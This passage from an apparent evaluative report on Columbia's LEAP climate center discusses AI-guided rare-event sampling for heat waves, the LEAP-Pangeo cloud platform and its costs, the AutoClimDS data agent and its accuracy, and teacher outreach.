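Copying and dropping also works with a physical model, where climate scientists call it rare event sampling. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) describes the aim as turning moderate events into severe ones, for example by steering a cyclone straight through the region of interest. The difficulty is to know early which simulations are promising. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), a French and American team left that judgment to an emulator. The method, AI+RES, estimates the odds of a week of extreme heat at the beginning of August:

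1. The team starts 400 simulations on 2 July in PlaSim, a simplified climate model that runs quickly.
2. At set times, the emulator forecasts from each simulation how hot the target week will be.
3. The program copies the simulations with the hottest forecasts and stops some of the others. It keeps track of the copying so that it can correct the final probabilities.
4. PlaSim continues from there, and the cycle repeats until August.

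PlaSim is fast enough for a direct check, so the team also ran it 50,000 times without steering. The table compares five methods with these reference runs for heat waves over France and the US Midwest.

| Method | Simulated summers | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim, plain counting | 400 | Good up to about once in 50 years |
| PlaSim with extreme-value statistics | 400 | Contains the right answer, but with up to four times the uncertainty of AI+RES |
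| Rare event sampling guided by current temperature | 400 | Levels off beyond about once in 100 years |
| Emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for events that occur once in a few decades |
| AI+RES | 400 | Good up to once in 50,000 years |

For a 10,000-year heat wave, the method was more than 100 times as efficient as plain counting by most measures. In France, the precision of the estimated probability improved less, by a factor of at most 25, and by about 10 for the rarest events.

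The claim about 50,000 years is stronger than the reference can support. In 50,000 summers, there are only about one 50,000-year heat wave and five 10,000-year heat waves. By the formula above, the reference has an error of 45% for the 10,000-year events. For heat waves that occur about once in 500 years or more often, its error is 10% or less, and the agreement is solid evidence.

The contrast between the last two rows matters most for LEAP. The same emulator that gave the wrong frequencies on its own was good enough for choosing which simulations to continue. In AI+RES, every heat wave comes from the physical model's equations, so a bad forecast wastes computing time but doesn't produce a false heat wave. The method is another way of combining AI with physics, the idea LEAP was founded on. But it still carries over PlaSim's errors, and Lancelin and colleagues don't examine how closely PlaSim's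 rare events resemble real ones.

### Whether the invented extremes are right

A model trained on few extremes may produce some that look convincing but could never happen, or produce extremes at the wrong rate. Researchers can test for this by leaving known extremes out of the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this for an AI weather model with "gray swan" cyclones, storms that are physically possible but absent from the training data. Such models perform poorly on events that have no precedent anywhere, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). But the team was surprised to find that a model could forecast a storm without precedent in one ocean basin if its training data included similar storms from another. This favors training on global data and suggests that LEAP's hurricane model, which is trained only on North Atlantic storms, could benefit from adding typhoons.

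The result for heat is more favorable. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI forecasts beat physics-based ones on record-breaking heat. The two findings needn't conflict. A record often exceeds the old one by a small margin, and a forecast starts from observed weather in which the heat may already be building. A model that has to generate a 1,000-year heat wave doesn't have those observations to start from.

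*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) compares rainstorms from a generator called StormGen with observed ones. Among the rarest 2%, about 120 of 6,000, the generated storms had nearly the same combinations of duration and peak intensity as the observed storms, and they weren't copies of the training data. The usual alternative, which moves real storms to new places, produced some short, intense storms that hardly occur in the observations. But a place with at least one storm a year gets a 1-in-50 storm at least once every 50 years on average. The observations contain too few 1,000-year storms to extend the comparison to them.

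Long reference simulations do reach that far, and there the emulator of Lancelin and colleagues failed despite 100 years of training data. In a 2025 talk, *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics*, the same group traced the errors to several sources, including missing land variables and networks' tendency to learn broad patterns better than fine ones. Dry soil makes heat waves worse, and an emulator without soil moisture can't distinguish a dry summer from a wet one. The missing variables are easier to fix, and a LEAP team could test the fix on CESM by training on one century of a long run and counting extremes in the rest.

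*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) presents a method that needs no examples, because it requires generated events to match statistics that researchers know in advance. For a 1,000-year event, though, researchers are usually still trying to find those statistics.

Generated weather can be checked against physics without a record of past extremes. Well above the ground and away from the tropics, for instance, the pressure pattern nearly determines the wind, so a map that departs far from this relationship is wrong, however realistic it looks. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) used a video version of cBottle to generate 1,000 different 66-hour histories for each of three disasters: the 2021 heat wave, Hurricane Ian and Superstorm Sandy. All the histories for one disaster end in the same observed weather. Ian's first landfall varied among its histories, so a planner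 could use them to see which other places might have been hit along the way.

In *Run it Back*, Lin and Barnes (2026) then checked these histories and found that the histories varied too little and that their winds did not fit the pressure pattern near the end. They built a second model, which works backward six hours at a time. It keeps wind and pressure consistent, but up to 22% of its runs became unstable within the 66 hours.

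Neither model generated a realistic range of histories for the heat wave. If they had, the true history would look typical of the set, but all 1,000 of the video model's histories began warmer than the true one, and all but 2 of the backward model's 778 stable runs began cooler. For Sandy, all the backward model's runs stayed stable, but some began with the hurricane implausibly far inland.

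## The shared cloud platform, training and public use

Anyone building on LEAP's work needs climate data, which are hard to move. Downloading the high-resolution version of ClimSim over a 100-megabit connection would take about 38 days. Satellite records are also spread across many separate archives. In *How Should Communities Adapt to the Changing Climate?* (Currin, 2024), Gentine said that until recently each NASA satellite had its own portal and format, and that scientists barely use many of the satellites.

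LEAP-Pangeo, the center's shared cloud platform, puts data and computers in the same place online. It uses tools from Pangeo, an older grassroots community of scientists and programmers who write open-source software for large climate datasets. LEAP adds a catalog of datasets, storage for them, and a website called the hub, where users run their own code next to the data.

### One analysis, from request to result

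Suppose a researcher wants to know how many days above 32°C each of 30 climate models projects for New York in a typical year around 2050. The models' daily maximum temperatures are part of CMIP6, an international comparison of about 100 models from 49 groups. NCEAS's *Zarr for Cloud Data Storage* (2025) explains that Google hosts a copy of the data in its cloud. A model with boxes 1° wide produces 64,800 values for each day, or about 260 kilobytes. Twenty years of daily values from 30 models come to 57 gigabytes, which the researcher needs to reduce to 30 numbers, one for each model.

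On the hub, the work would go like this:

1. The researcher logs in with a GitHub account and chooses a software environment and a machine size. The machine, which is in a Google data center in Iowa, takes up to a few minutes to start.
2. In a notebook, a web page that combines code, text and figures, a line of Python opens each dataset. Only small text files that describe the grid, dates and units are read at this point.
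3. The researcher selects the years 2041 to 2060 and the box that contains New York. The data are in a format called Zarr, which Pangeo prefers for the cloud because it divides each array into compressed chunks. The machine fetches only the chunks that overlap the selection.
4. The machine counts the hot days in each model and draws a chart. The chart is all that travels to the researcher's laptop.
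5. The researcher saves the result in shared storage and notes the exact version of the software environment, so that a colleague can rerun the code under the same conditions.

The shape of the chunks determines how much the third step saves. If each chunk covers the whole globe for a year, the machine has to read all 57 gigabytes to get one box. If the chunks are tiles 10° on a side, the machine reads only the tile containing New York, one of 648, which is about 90 megabytes. But somebody who wants a world map for a single day then has to open all 648. Whoever puts a dataset in the cloud has to guess which kind of request will be more common.

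To add a dataset, a scientist writes what Pangeo calls a recipe, a program that fetches the files from their original archive, converts them and stores the result. LEAP planned to keep these recipes on GitHub and have them run automatically when needed.

The hub has supported original research as well as routine analysis. 2i2c's *A global network of community hubs for interactive learning and discovery* describes a study in which Julius Busecke and colleagues separated the heat passing between sea and air into large-scale and small-scale parts. Climate models overlook the small-scale part.

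### Who can use it, and who pays

What a user can do depends on the level of access, which LEAP's *Getting Started* sets out:

| Level | Intended for | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The wider LEAP community, such as newsletter subscribers | Low-powered notebooks, permission to read all stored data, and space for files that LEAP deletes after 7 days |
| Education | Participants in bootcamps, courses and summer programs | Up to 4 processor cores and 32 GB of memory |
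| Research | Scientists with LEAP funding or a referral from a LEAP scientist | Up to 16 cores and 128 GB, with graphics processors |

Columbia Engineering describes the platform as open to researchers anywhere, which is true of much of the data but not all of the computing. Researchers without a referral get a low-powered notebook, and those with one have to reapply every six months. In March 2025, more than three years into the grant, LEAP still described the public level as coming soon.

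Usage of the hub is modest. In August 2026, 2i2c, the non-profit that runs it, counted 65 monthly users, with a peak of 173 over the previous year. August is a quiet month at universities, and a class or bootcamp can raise the number. 2i2c's *Open infrastructure for research and education* lists more than 6,500 active users in over 90 communities, or roughly 70 each, so LEAP's hub is about average. These counts exclude people who take data from LEAP's public storage without logging in to the hub.

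That public storage is part of the Open Storage Network, where downloads are free. Data in LEAP's Google storage are available only through the hub, although anyone can browse the catalog. The Open Storage Network system has a capacity of about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and the high-resolution ClimSim would fill about 4% of it. LEAP shares the system with M²LInES, Zanna's separately funded ocean project.

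There seems to be no public figure for what LEAP pays. 2i2c's *Service description* lists a basic price of $15,000 a year plus usage, and 2i2c passes on the cloud companies' charges without a markup. The basic fee is small for a center with $5 million a year, so most of the cost is probably for storage, computing and staff. At a typical commercial price of about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a full petabyte would cost around $240,000 a year, though the Open Storage Network may be cheaper.

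LEAP has not publicly named anyone to maintain the platform after NSF's money ends in 2031. Its sustainability plan relies largely on using and improving existing open-source tools instead of writing its own, and 2i2c guarantees its members the right to take their setup elsewhere. The software should therefore survive, but neither arrangement pays for storage or for someone to update the datasets. M²LInES and NCAR would be natural candidates to take over, since M²LInES already shares the storage and LEAP wanted it to be accessible from NCAR's computers. A smaller successor might keep only the datasets that are hard to recreate and drop the copies of public archives.

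### An agent that answers residents' questions

Free notebooks only help people who can program. At LEAP's September 2026 panel on AI agents, Sarika de Bruyn, who manages the center's data and computing, described an AI agent that anyone can ask about their own area. One resident had used it to campaign for sprinkler caps, which turn a fire hydrant into a shower on hot days. According to Columbia Climate School, de Bruyn said the campaign succeeded because the agent let the resident "prove that their neighborhood is susceptible to heat waves in the coming years".

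De Bruyn was probably talking about AutoClimDS, which LEAP built with Amazon Web Services (AWS), or a later version of it. A general-purpose language model tends to invent dataset names or choose data for the wrong years or places, so in *AutoClimDS*, Jaber, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them. The graph covers about 208,000 datasets, half of them observations and half simulations, from NASA's and NOAA's catalogs, the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather, and CMIP6. For each dataset, it records details such as the variables, region, period and where to download it.

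A language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the published version) turns each question into a search of the graph. The agent filters the matches by place and date and tries the download links, starting with the kind most likely to work. It then writes Python code, runs it in an isolated environment and returns a figure. If every link fails, it searches the web for instructions, then looks for another dataset with the same variable.

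None of these sources includes LEAP's machine-learned representations of clouds or eddies. A resident who asks about future heat therefore gets projections from existing models, and LEAP was founded to reduce the disagreements among those models.

The agent checks that each link works, the file opens, and its contents have the expected structure. AWS's *Democratizing climate data science* also describes a verification agent that looks for poor data, contradictions and violations of physical limits. These checks would catch a damaged file or an air temperature of 200°C, but they are much less likely to catch a plausible answer to the wrong question, such as a count of hot days based on daily averages instead of daily maximums. An expert could find that mistake because the system keeps all the code it writes, but the people who most need the agent are the least able to read that code.

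Nobody appears to have published the system's accuracy on questions from the public. The published figures are for narrower tasks, including matching a description to one of 2,308 variables in CESM. Jaber and colleagues give the accuracy of this matching as 99.17% in one place, but elsewhere report 93.45% for finding the exact variable and 99.87% for finding the right group of similar variables. At 93.45%, the system picks the wrong variable about once in 15 tries. Finding the right group doesn't guarantee the right variable, because a group could include both average and maximum temperature.

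The team also asked the agent to reproduce sea-level figures from a New York City climate report, without telling it which datasets to use. The agent found a rise of 0.112 inches a year at the Battery tide gauge, compared with 0.11 in the report, and matched the report's faster rate of 0.150 inches a year for 1993 to 2017. These results are good evidence that it can find the right record and fit a line to it. In a second test, on New York's future temperatures, the agent combined several models, but the team reports no independent answer to compare the result with.

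Jaber and colleagues conclude that the knowledge graph is indispensable because GPT-5.1 with web search failed at the same tasks. The comparison can't show that, because AutoClimDS also had a different language model, specialized download tools and stored login credentials. Running AutoClimDS without its graph would be a fairer test. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-5.1, so a current one might find the datasets by itself.

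The hydrant story is not much evidence of accuracy either. A global model's grid boxes are so wide that every neighborhood in New York gets nearly the same projection. Trees, pavement and buildings make some blocks hotter than others, but CMIP6 models don't represent them at that scale. Satellite maps of surface temperature could show which blocks are hottest now. A neighborhood will almost certainly have more heat waves, but so will the one next to it. The resident may not have needed the analysis if this happened in New York, where firehouses lend spray caps free to adults who ask. The analysis did apparently give the resident the confidence to ask, and this is the only case LEAP has publicized of a resident using its tools to get something changed.

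### Teachers, hackers and lectures

LEAP's largest effort for schools is a free, five-day summer institute for New York City teachers. It is part of the outreach NSF requires, and LEAP runs it with the city's public schools and Teachers College, Columbia's school of education. Participants received $1,000 each in 2024, according to Teachers College (2024). The institute covers the basics of climate change and how to teach it in any subject, including English and math, but has little to do with machine learning.

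Columbia Engineering says the education initiative reached more than 70 teachers, which looks like an undercount. Forty elementary school teachers took part in 2023, according to Teachers College's *Educators Build Capacity to Teach Climate Change with TC Institute* (2023), and 45 high school teachers took part in 2025, according to the college's *Building Community to Support Climate Change Education* (2025). Those two groups total 85, without counting 2024.

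Some evidence suggests that the training reached classrooms. In April 2024, about 40 educators returned to describe how they had used what they learned at the previous summer's institute in lessons on subjects such as food equity and sustainable building (Teachers College's *New Findings on Climate Attitudes Learning Outcomes Offer Insight*). These were the teachers' own accounts, and those who had not taught such lessons had less reason to return.

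*Changing Minds, Building Capacity*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, formally evaluates the summer institute by comparing it with a shorter, partly online winter one. It measures changes in what teachers know about the climate, how prepared they feel to teach it, and how relevant they think it is. These measures suit a teachers' course, but they don't show whether students learn more. The evaluation is not fully independent, because NSF's grant assigned Teachers College both to create the school program and to evaluate LEAP's education work (Teachers College's *TC to Partner with Columbia on Climate Change Education Initiatives*).

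LEAP promised in its proposal to grade its university students' finished projects against set standards and to check later whether the students had continued in climate data science or applied for internships. It doesn't seem to have published the results. Columbia Engineering mentions bootcamps but doesn't say how many people attended or what they could do afterward.

The three-day hackathon at the American Museum of Natural History in January 2026 brought together more than 75 participants, 15 members of community groups and 14 mentors. One participant describes the work in NJ, in *Urban Futures 2026*. A team of four, with a mentor and a community leader from Stapleton on Staten Island, used city data and FloodNet, a network of street flood sensors, to map the neighborhood's persistent flooding. The team then used the museum's planetarium to present a plan for reducing the flooding. For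 a neighborhood that already floods, such measurements are more useful than a global model's projection. Columbia Engineering reports the attendance but not whether any of the teams' plans went ahead.

The school also says that LEAP's weekly lectures in climate data science have drawn hundreds of participants. In the summer of 2026, LEAP scheduled four free talks between late May and late July (LEAP (2026)). The proposal had promised a separate series for the general public, with four events a year, each for 200 people in person and 500 online (LEAP). Columbia Engineering's summary of the first five years does not mention that series.
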